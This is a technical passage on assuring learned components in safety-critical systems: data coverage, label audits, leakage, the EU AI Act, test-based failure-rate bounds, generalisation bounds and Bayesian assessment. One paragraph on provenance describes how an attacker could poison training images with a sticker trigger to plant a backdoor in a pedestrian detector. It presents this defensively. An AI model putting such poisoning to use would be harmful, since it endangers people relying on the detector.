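Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center tried the stricter standard of covering every combination of input intervals. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* studies VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system's five inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the previous advisory. Dividing these into intervals gave 55,296,000 combinations.

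The team reduced this number in two stages. The simulations held the intruder's vertical speed constant, so they gave it a single bin. They also merged the nine possible previous advisories into one, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed combinations that they judged unable to lead to a conflict. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and the team defined a conflict as a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest relative altitude that can still lead to a conflict is therefore:

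h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet

With six seconds left, the limit is 420 feet, so the team did not need to cover larger separations at that moment. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. This left 76,416 combinations. Their existing 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

Stefani and colleagues had not designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure does not count against VerticalCAS. But almost two million rows left more than 97% of the relevant combinations empty, so the number of rows is a poor measure of coverage. The most useful result was the list of empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. A filled combination shows only that someone ran the system with that combination, not that the system behaved correctly, as Stefani and colleagues say.

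Some of the reductions are safer than others. The altitude limit follows from physics. Merging the previous advisories is a matter of judgement. The system takes the previous advisory as an input, so testing could miss a fault that appears only after a "descend" advisory, even though the combination counts as covered. Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, because a wrong advisory could turn them back towards each other. An assessor should ask for the reason behind every exclusion and examine most closely those that remove the most combinations.

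### Comparing the data with the conditions of use

Data can cover every condition and still contain them in the wrong proportions. In a later paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use "representativeness" to mean the match between the data and the expected frequencies. Their simulated relative altitudes for VerticalCAS spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 90% of the bins, but nearly all the altitudes lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was spread over 2,800 feet on either side.

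The target in that study came from expert judgement, so the mismatch could mean that the experts were wrong. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving the target from real operating data where they exist, then from simulations, then from physical reasoning, and last from expert opinion. The team should record which source it used.

They compared three measures of the mismatch. Let P(x) be the expected share of condition x, Q(x) its share in the data, and n the number of samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is:

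D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

It is zero if the shares agree. The chi-squared statistic is χ² = n × Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² ÷ P(x). Cramér's V is √(χ² ÷ n), where dividing by n removes the effect of sample size.

Suppose the detector's makers expect the following weather:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share in use | 70% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| Share in the data | 75.75% | 19% | 2.25% | 3% |

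Here D is 0.031, which Stefani and colleagues would rate "excellent" because it is below 0.05, and V is 0.19, which they would rate "good". χ² is about 736, and any value above 7.8 is enough to reject the match at the usual 5% level. Large data sets almost always fail the chi-squared test, so Stefani and colleagues stopped using it as a criterion. But the ratings for D and V are no more helpful here, since the data contain less than half of the expected snow. The rating ranges are offered as engineering guidance, and no regulator has adopted them. If snow is dangerous, the team should set a separate minimum for it.

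### Weighting the gaps by risk

An unweighted coverage score treats an empty pair of harmless conditions like a missing child behind a parked car. One remedy is to give each pair c a weight w(c) that rises with the harm a missed detection could do. If f(c) is 1 for a filled pair and 0 for an empty one, then:

weighted coverage = Σ w(c) × f(c) ÷ Σ w(c)

Suppose 80 of the 115 pairs have weight 1, 25 have weight 3, and the 10 most dangerous have weight 10. The weights add up to 255. If snow at dusk is one of the ten and is the only empty pair, weighted coverage is 245 ÷ 255, or 96.1%. That is lower than the unweighted 99.1% but still seems acceptable, so each of the ten dangerous pairs also needs its own minimum number of examples, which a surplus in other pairs cannot offset.

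Weighting by frequency alone would be a mistake, because many dangerous conditions are rare. Random collection also finds them slowly. If a condition occurs in one input out of 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once among n random samples is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 30,000. Collecting 100 examples would take about a million samples. The samples also have to be independent. A camera that records 10 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but they all come from one drive and probably one kind of weather.

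The most dangerous cases are rare in real use, so a test set that copies the frequencies of real use will contain few of them. Adding many more would make the set unrepresentative, so it is better to keep two sets. The team can use the representative set to estimate the overall failure rate, and a second set, full of dangerous cases, to check each dangerous condition separately.

#### Dataset fault trees

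Fault trees offer a more systematic way to connect groups of data with hazards. In ordinary fault tree analysis, engineers put an unwanted event at the top and work down through its causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. In *Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems by Fault Tree and Testing*, Aoki, Kawakami and colleagues (2018) extended this analysis to handle data sets. They use the tree to derive a recognition rate that the classifier must reach, then test the classifier and judge statistically whether it has done so.

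An invented example shows how such a calculation could work for the pedestrian detector. Suppose the car may fail to notice at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and a separate radar misses one in 100. The top event needs both sensors to fail, so if their failures are independent, the detector may also miss one in 100. The team could divide this 1% among groups of pedestrians:

| Group | Share of pedestrians | Allowed miss rate | Contribution to the total |
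|---|---|---|---|
| In full view | 80% | 0.5% | 0.40% |
| Partly hidden | 19% | 3% | 0.57% |
| Wheelchair users | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| All | 100% | | 1.00% |

The independence assumption is the weakest part. A parked van can hide a child from the camera and the radar at once, so multiplying the two miss rates gives a figure that is much too low. The total can also hide a bad result for a small group. A detector that missed 40% of wheelchair users would add only 0.4 percentage points to the total, and a better result for people in full view could offset that. The detector therefore has to meet the limit for each group, even if the total is acceptable.

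Aoki and colleagues tried their method on a neural network that reads handwritten characters. Silva Neto and colleagues count this line of work among the case studies with positive results. The trial suggests that the steps are feasible, but misreading a character is not dangerous, so the trial could not test whether the target rates would keep people safe. The method also still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the groups and find their frequencies.

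### Collected and synthetic data for rare cases

Once the team knows which cases are missing, it has several ways to obtain them.

| Source | Advantage | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Real images in natural proportions | Very few rare cases |
| Targeted driving, such as going out at dusk when snow is forecast | Real images of the missing condition | They may all come from one town or one storm |
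| Staged trials with actors or dummies | The team controls the conditions and nobody is in danger | Actors and dummies may not move like ordinary pedestrians |
| Simulation or image generation | Large numbers at low cost, and a simulator knows the correct labels | The detector may respond to peculiarities of the simulator |

Ashmore and colleagues list it as an open problem to show that synthetic data suit the real operating domain and not just a quirk of the simulation. They also point to cases where simulator bugs have affected learned systems. For staged trials, they expect an experimental plan that justifies the chosen conditions.

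A team can check a simulator against conditions for which it has both real and simulated images. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in real images of rain at night, but only 0.5% in simulated ones. A simulated miss rate of 0.5% for snow at dusk is then too optimistic to put in a safety case. Even if the two rates had matched for rain, the real and simulated rates for snow could differ, because the simulator may draw falling snow badly.

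Synthetic images are therefore more useful for training and for finding failures than for the final estimate. If the detector misses a simulated wheelchair user, an engineer can judge from the image whether a real camera could record something similar. Detecting every simulated wheelchair user is evidence of real performance only to the extent that the simulator copies the world accurately. The final test set should consist of collected images where possible, with any simulated results reported separately.

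### Auditing the labels

A learned component can be more accurate than the labels used to test it. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers is wrong on 0.1% of images, and annotators independently mislabel 1%. The classifier disagrees with the label when exactly one of them is wrong. With e for the true error rate and l for the label error rate:

measured error = e × (1 − l) + l × (1 − e) = 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 1.1%

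About 110 of 10,000 images count as errors, but the classifier is right on about 100 of them. Halving its true error rate to 0.05% lowers the measured rate only from 1.10% to 1.05%.

Correcting for this afterwards requires a very accurate value of l. Rearranging the formula gives e = (measured error − l) ÷ (1 − 2l). If the team believes l is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the team will estimate the classifier's error at 0.2%, twice the true value. If the team believes l is 1.1%, the estimate falls slightly below zero.

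Rechecking the 110 disagreements is much more effective, and people can do it in a day. But this method relies on the detector's mistakes being independent of the annotators'. If annotators tend to overlook half-hidden pedestrians and the detector has learned from their labels, both will be wrong about the same images. The detector's answers on those images count as correct, so nobody rechecks them. The auditors therefore also need to check a random sample of the images on which the detector and the labels agree.

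#### What recent audits found

Missing labels are common in the public data sets that researchers use to train and compare object detectors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs. Several people in turn marked every object they could find, others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people then classified each object. Experts checked 500 or 600 images from each data set to estimate how many objects the old and new labels missed.

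| Data set | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing after re-annotation | Clear, larger objects without a label, relative to the number of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |

The first figure for KITTI overstates how many objects its makers missed by mistake, because it includes regions that they deliberately left unlabelled. The last column counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which at least 80% of the annotators' answers agreed. This measure is more relevant to the pedestrian detector. With KITTI's camera, a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at a distance of about 30 metres, and most of the missing objects are smaller than that. But 2.4% is still 24 times the 0.1% limit in the example requirement.

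Smaller audits of KITTI also found many gaps in its labels. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators correcting 97 images removed 41 of the 566 original boxes and added 430. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly left their ranking the same. This is reassuring when choosing between detectors, but less so for a safety case, which depends on the absolute error rate.

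Software that searches for label errors cannot yet replace people. In the 2025 study of KITTI, it missed up to 66% of the errors. Penquitt and colleagues report that detection methods that worked well on artificial errors struggled with real ones. The 2025 study also found that low-quality relabelling may introduce more errors than it fixes.

#### Carrying out an audit

These results suggest some rules for an audit. Auditors should sample images rather than labels at random, because a sample of labels cannot include a missing one. They should first examine each image without its existing boxes, because Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators sometimes accept a proposed class too readily, although the effect varied between data sets and was weak or absent in KITTI. They should also report results for each group separately, since an average over all pedestrians gives little information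 about wheelchair users.

Showing that labelling errors are rare requires many checks. If auditors examine 3,000 independently chosen pedestrians and find no labelling errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If they examine only 300 and find none, the bound rises to about 1%.

Some labelling disagreements have no right answer until the labelling instructions define one. Ashmore and colleagues ask, for example, whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The instructions should settle such cases by how the choice of label affects the hazard. A single class may be enough if the car has to stop for both, but annotators need a definition if the car predicts the paths of cyclists differently.

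### Checking provenance and independence

The team should record when, where and with which camera each image was taken, who labelled it, which version of the instructions they followed, and how the image was then processed. Without this record, an assessor cannot tell whether an image is relevant to the operating domain, and the team cannot find all the images affected by a camera fault.

Provenance also matters for security. An attacker who can add images to the training set can install a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker wishes when a particular pattern appears. For instance, the attacker might add pictures of people beside a certain sticker, all labelled "no pedestrian". An ordinary test would probably not reveal this, because the test images do not contain the sticker. Ashmore and colleagues describe detecting backdoors as an open problem, and recommend taking data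 only from trusted sources and protecting them in transit. Digital fingerprints of the files can show whether anyone has later changed them.

The team can use the same records to keep the training, validation and test sets independent. Video makes this difficult because neighbouring frames are almost identical. For example, a car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour moves one metre between frames if its camera records 10 frames per second. If the team randomly assigns 70% of the frames to training, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. If the team also counts the next four frames on either side, the chance is practically 100%.

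The detector can then succeed on a test image by matching a coat and wall that also appeared in the training images, so the test is weak evidence of how well it detects people who were not in the training data. This form of data leakage lowers the measured error rate without improving the model.

To prevent this, the team should assign each drive to a single set before doing anything else with the images. If it first adds mirrored or brightened copies, a copy of a test image can end up in the training set. Even separate drives may pass the same houses and parked cars, so a stricter split also separates places and dates. An assessor can check the split using the time and position records, or have a program find the most similar training image for each test image and look at the closest matches. The team can also estimate how much leakage matters by training the model once with a random split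 and once with a split by drive, and comparing the error rates.

Splitting by drive also gives a more realistic idea of the test set's size. If 3,000 test frames come from 60 short clips, they are closer to 60 independent scenes than to 3,000.

Ashmore and colleagues use "leakage" for a related problem, in which the training data contain information that the system will not have in use. One of their examples is a patient identifier that has distinctive values for people already diagnosed. Similarly, if a team recorded most of its pedestrians with one camera and most of its empty streets with another, the model could use a small difference in colour between the cameras to tell them apart. A surprisingly strong link between an output and an incidental feature is a warning sign of leakage.

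A test set can also lose its independence if engineers look at the test results, change the model and test again, because they begin to fit the model to the test set. Ashmore and colleagues describe a separate set of verification data that an independent team can hold. Having an independent team hold this data is the safest arrangement for a component that can injure people.

### Standards and law on data

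The ISO/IEC 5259 series contains the general standards for this work, covering data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 gives an overview and terms, Part 2 defines measures of data quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, and Part 4 describes processes, including the labelling of training data. These four parts were published in 2024, and Part 5, on governance, in 2025. The series does not set a maximum label error rate or a minimum number of images, since these depend on the use. An organisation has to choose its own measures and targets and show that it works to them, so an assessor can learn little from a claim of conformity without seeing the targets.

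Aviation guidance is more specific about coverage. According to Stefani and colleagues' summary of EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should record requirements for the completeness, representativeness and traceable origin of all three data sets, then show that the test data cover the whole operating domain. EASA also anticipates evidence of pairwise coverage and of independent sampling between data sets. The concept paper does not specify how complete or representative the data must be.

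Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used. The provider must document where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what assumptions it made. It must also look for biases and gaps and address them. The Act sets no numerical limits either, so a provider can use coverage tables and label audits like those above as evidence but will have to justify its thresholds.

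Article 10 applies directly to safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act also applied it to AI in products such as medical devices, if an outside body has to assess them. The article does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in an ordinary car. For road vehicles, aircraft and trains covered by their own safety laws, the Act only requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws.

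The original text set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as traffic management, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A provider should take the date from the consolidated text in force and start keeping provenance records well before it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them years after the data was recorded.

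## Estimating the failure rate on unseen inputs

With an independent test set, an assessor can estimate how often the component will fail on inputs that were not in its training data. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define this failure rate as:

failure rate = Σ Op(x) × wrong(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. The operational profile, Op(x), is the probability that x occurs in use, and wrong(x) is 1 if the component's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Bensalem and colleagues point out that this rate is the same as the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

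A demand is one occasion when the component has to do its job. For the pedestrian detector, it makes sense to count each encounter with a pedestrian as one demand, because missing a pedestrian in one frame does little harm if the detector finds them in the next.

### The limit after a clean test

Suppose the detector fails in a proportion p of encounters, and the team tests it on n independent ones. It succeeds each time with probability 1 − p, so it passes the whole test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean result:

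(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n. If the test produces one failure, the team has to count both ways of getting at most one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7 ÷ n. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit | Tests needed to show at most 1 failure in 10,000 |
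|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 clean tests but extends the test to 47,000 after one failure, a detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a 7.6% chance of passing rather than 5%.

A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 30,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000.

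*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies this arithmetic to the targets in IEC 61508. The strictest level allows less than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, or less than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for a function that runs continuously. Demonstrating the hourly target at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

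Machine-learning texts often use Hoeffding's bound instead. With 95% confidence, it puts the true failure rate at no more than:

observed rate + √(ln(20) ÷ 2n)

At n = 10,000 the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so if there are no failures, Hoeffding's bound is 1.2%, while the exact limit is 0.03%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it allows for any amount of variation between 0 and 1, whereas test results vary little when failures are rare. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with Hoeffding's bound would take 150 million tests without a failure. The difference is smaller when failures are common. With 200 failures in 10,000 tests, Hoeffding's bound is 3.2% and the exact limit is about 2.25%. The exact calculation is almost always the better choice for a safety case.

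### What the limit assumes

The derivation multiplies probabilities, so the tests have to be independent, and frames from the same clip are not. If 30,000 images amount to only 600 independent tests and there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5%, which is 50 times higher than if every image counted as an independent test.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require perfect detection of failures. If the testers notice only a fraction d of them, the limit after an apparently clean test rises to 3 ÷ (n × d), so it doubles if they overlook half. Detecting failures is particularly difficult with data from the road. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without braking, so an engineer has to reconstruct it from the recorded data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing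 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe methods for doing this but warn that the answer depends on the simulation model.

The inputs must also have the same distribution in the test as in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a "similar" distribution is not enough. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The inputs in the supplier's records never include this combination, so the records show a long history without failures. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will get regular failures, even though its inputs otherwise match the supplier's. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

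Nobody can prove that two distributions of street images are identical, so the team has to identify the differences that could affect the detector and either show that they are small or measure their effect.

The last assumption is that nobody used the test set to choose the model. Suppose a team runs the same 10,000 tests on 20 versions of the detector, each with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing every test. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the team will pick that one. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the 20 versions, which raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to ln(20 ÷ 0.05) ÷ n, or about 6 ÷ n. A new test set is better, because a team rarely keeps an accurate count of everything it has tried.

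### Weighting by the operational profile

Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 4% at night. If s is the share of encounters that happen at night, then:

overall failure rate = (1 − s) × 0.1% + s × 4%

The same model has an overall failure rate of about 0.3% in a car with 5% of its encounters at night, and 2.05% in a taxi with 50% at night, which is about seven times as high. A single failure rate is therefore incomplete unless the safety case also states the profile. If the team reports the day and night rates separately, a taxi company can calculate its own overall rate without new tests.

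Separate reporting requires enough tests in each group. A test of 10,000 encounters in the first car's proportions includes only 500 at night, so even with no failures the limit for night driving is 0.6%. In stratified testing, the team chooses the number of tests in each group, such as 5,000 by day and 5,000 at night. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 97.5% confidence, which changes the 3 in the formula to about 3.7. If neither group has a failure, the limit is 0.074% for each and therefore for any mixture of day and night driving. The unstratified test gives a lower overall limit of 0.03%, but only for a car with 5% night use.

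The guarantee for any mixture of groups holds only if conditions within each group stay the same. If the night tests were run on lit streets, they provide little evidence about a taxi that works on unlit roads. Splitting the night group would help, but each split requires more tests. With 20 groups, showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in every group at once takes about 6,000 failure-free tests per group, or 120,000 in total, while showing it for the overall rate takes 3,000. The hazard analysis should determine which groups justify the additional tests.

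In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict whether simulated control systems, including an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter, would reach an unsafe state within a set time. They measured the errors on an independent test set and calculated a Wilson interval for each error rate. This interval remains usable when failures are very rare, whereas the usual textbook interval has zero width after a test with no errors, which would imply that the component never fails. They also used hypothesis tests to check whether the error rates met stated limits, and they evaluated the networks separately in different regions of the state space, because a network with good average accuracy may be unreliable in some of them.

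The best network for each system had an accuracy between 99.82% and 100%, and wrongly predicted safety in at most 0.07% of cases. But Phan and colleagues drew their test states uniformly from the state space, and a real quadcopter does not spend equal time in every state, so these are not failure rates for real use. They also divided the number of unsafe states the network missed by the total number of test states, including safe ones, so an assessor should always check the denominator of a reported rate. If 10% of the states were unsafe, a rate of 0.07% would mean that the network missed 0.7% of the unsafe states.

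### Bounds from the training data

The correction for trying 20 versions also applies, in principle, to training, because a learning algorithm uses the training set to choose one model from an enormous number of candidates. A generalisation bound adds a penalty for that choice to the error rate on the training set, which gives an upper limit on the true error rate. Most of these bounds need no held-out data, which makes them attractive when labelled examples are scarce.

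In a simple version, L is the number of bits needed to write down the trained model in a code that the team fixed before training, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong:

penalty = √((L × ln(2) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2n)

With L = 0, this is Hoeffding's bound. With 70,000 training images and δ = 5%, keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points requires a model of at most about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each has a penalty of about 40, or 4,000 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information.

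Older bounds measure the choice of models by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the available models can produce every possible combination of "yes" and "no" answers. One standard form of the penalty is:

√((d × (ln(2n ÷ d) + 1) + ln(4 ÷ δ)) ÷ n)

A simple linear classifier for images of 100 by 100 pixels has a VC dimension of d = 10,001. With 70,000 images, its penalty is already 72 percentage points. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports that VC bounds for deep networks are either vacuous or too hard to compute.

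PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a probability distribution over models. The team fixes a distribution P before it uses the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues give, the penalty is:

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n ÷ δ)) ÷ 2n)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far training has moved Q from P. If Q has moved only slightly, the penalty is small, even for a network with millions of weights. But with 70,000 images the penalty is 0.8 percentage points even if training has not changed Q from P at all. Some variants shrink faster when the training error is close to zero, but they still include the divergence.

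#### How tight current bounds are

Bazinet and colleagues conclude that most bounds either are vacuous for medium-sized and large networks or apply only to a modified version of the network. By contrast, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes as a misconception the idea that PAC-Bayes bounds cover only randomised or unrealistically compressed networks, and cites informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

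Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, avoid counting models. They divide the input space into regions and compute a penalty from the number of training examples in each. They report informative bounds for 30 unmodified image classifiers with up to 600 million parameters, trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. For one large network with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%. But Bazinet and colleagues consider this type of bound vacuous.

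Their own method uses a substitute model that is simple enough to have a tight bound on its error rate. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the substitute is wrong too or the two models disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the substitute's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which the team can measure on new images without labelling them. If the substitute's error rate is at most 5% and the models disagree on at most 3% of images, the original's error rate is at most 8%. The resulting bound can never be lower than the substitute's, so the method is of little use if only a complex model is accurate enough.

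Even the favourable results are far from what a braking function needs. A bound of 30% is 3,000 times a target of 1 in 10,000, and a network with a 20% error rate would fail that target even if the bound were exact. More data would close the gap very slowly. Than and Phan estimate that the penalty in their general bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many examples. These bounds also assume that the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the data. A team with 30,000 independent labelled encounters will learn much more about the failure rate by keeping them for a test.

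#### Using a bound in the hazard analysis

Safety engineers have nevertheless considered how they would use a tight bound. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose training the model, measuring its error rate in controlled experiments, calculating a generalisation bound, and repeating these steps with more data until the bound is low enough. Engineers would then put the bound into the hazard analysis and compare the result with a tolerable hazard rate.

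For example, suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours, and a radar whose failures are independent of the detector's misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If the detector's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the car overlooks a pedestrian at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour (0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.01). If the bound on the detector's failure rate is 30%, the figure rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 3,000 times a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁸. The system would then fail the assessment even if the detector's true failure rate were much lower.

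Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the bounds available in 2020 were orders of magnitude too loose. They also note that if the team in their cycle keeps adding difficult cases to the training data, the data no longer follow the distribution in use, and the bound may become invalid. The framework works just as well with a limit from a held-out test, which is the better input for now.

### When the target is too low to test

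Testing can demonstrate a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands but not the strictest hourly targets, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

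Finding and fixing faults would take too long to reach the target failure rate. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

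Faster testing helps only in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input per day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers could run ten inputs a second. A pedestrian detector can also process recorded images quickly, but the team still has to find and label millions of new encounters. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

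#### Redundancy

One reply is that no single component has to meet the target. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output. If each fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two or more fail together about 3 times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

Experiments have not supported the independence assumption. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A short test can easily miss shared failures. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 100,000, a year of testing will probably show none, and the engineers may then claim a failure rate about 300 times too low.

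The same difficulty affects a camera and a radar. Suppose the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the engineers want to show that the radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the pedestrians the camera misses. They need about 300 camera misses in which the radar detected the pedestrian, and collecting them takes about 3 million encounters. Showing directly that both sensors fail together at most once in a million encounters also takes about 3 million, so dividing the system into two sensors does not reduce the testing unless the engineers have another argument that the sensors fail independently.

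Engineers can argue for a lower system failure rate by adding a simple backup written by programmers. They may be able to verify it so thoroughly that they are 99% confident it has no faults. Whether the backup has a fault does not depend on which input arrives, so they can multiply the remaining 1% doubt by the learned component's failure rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability that the learned component fails and a fault makes the backup fail too is 1 in a million, even if a faulty backup fails every time it is needed. The argument covers only faults in the backup, not cases where a fault-free backup does not stop the car because its sensor did not detect a child.

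Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a learned model could serve as the fault-free backup, because its failures are too easy to find. They propose running the model alongside a monitor that rejects inputs unlike those the model has handled correctly, so that the statistical guarantee has to cover only the accepted inputs. They have not yet derived the combined guarantee. A monitor could also achieve safety by rejecting every input, but the model's output would then never be used.

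#### Prior evidence

Before the final test, engineers already know something about a system from simulations, the verification of its safety mechanisms and experience with similar products. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior.

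Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit that no real system could beat. The method then finds the distribution that fits these statements and gives the least support to the claim. For a clean test and a required failure rate p, this distribution puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n clean tests, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is:

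θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

To find the number of tests, the assessor converts confidence into odds:

n ≈ ln(required odds ÷ prior odds) ÷ (p − ε)

Suppose the detector must fail at most once in 10,000 encounters, the goal was once in 100,000, and the required confidence is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the detector meets the goal, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and about 8,300 tests without a failure are enough. An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs 33,000 such tests, and one with 10% needs 57,000, almost twice the 30,000 given by the ordinary calculation.

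Zhao and colleagues apply the method to fatal accidents. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that an autonomous car is as safe as a human driver, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their calculation requires 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and 476 million given 10%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also concludes that high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible.

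The savings can disappear after a failure. In the detector example, one failure raises the requirement from 8,300 tests to about 260,000 if the assessor uses Zhao and colleagues' lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ on the failure rate. A component that good would almost never fail, so a single failure is strong evidence that the component is worse. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁷, the requirement is about 77,000 tests. Salako and Muhammad suggest supporting a higher limit with published results, such as the errors that remain in the best pedestrian detectors.

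The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the engineering goal. Its greatest weakness is the prior confidence. An assessor will find it difficult to justify 90% confidence that a new detector is ten times better than required, and must not base that figure on the same tests that will later update it.

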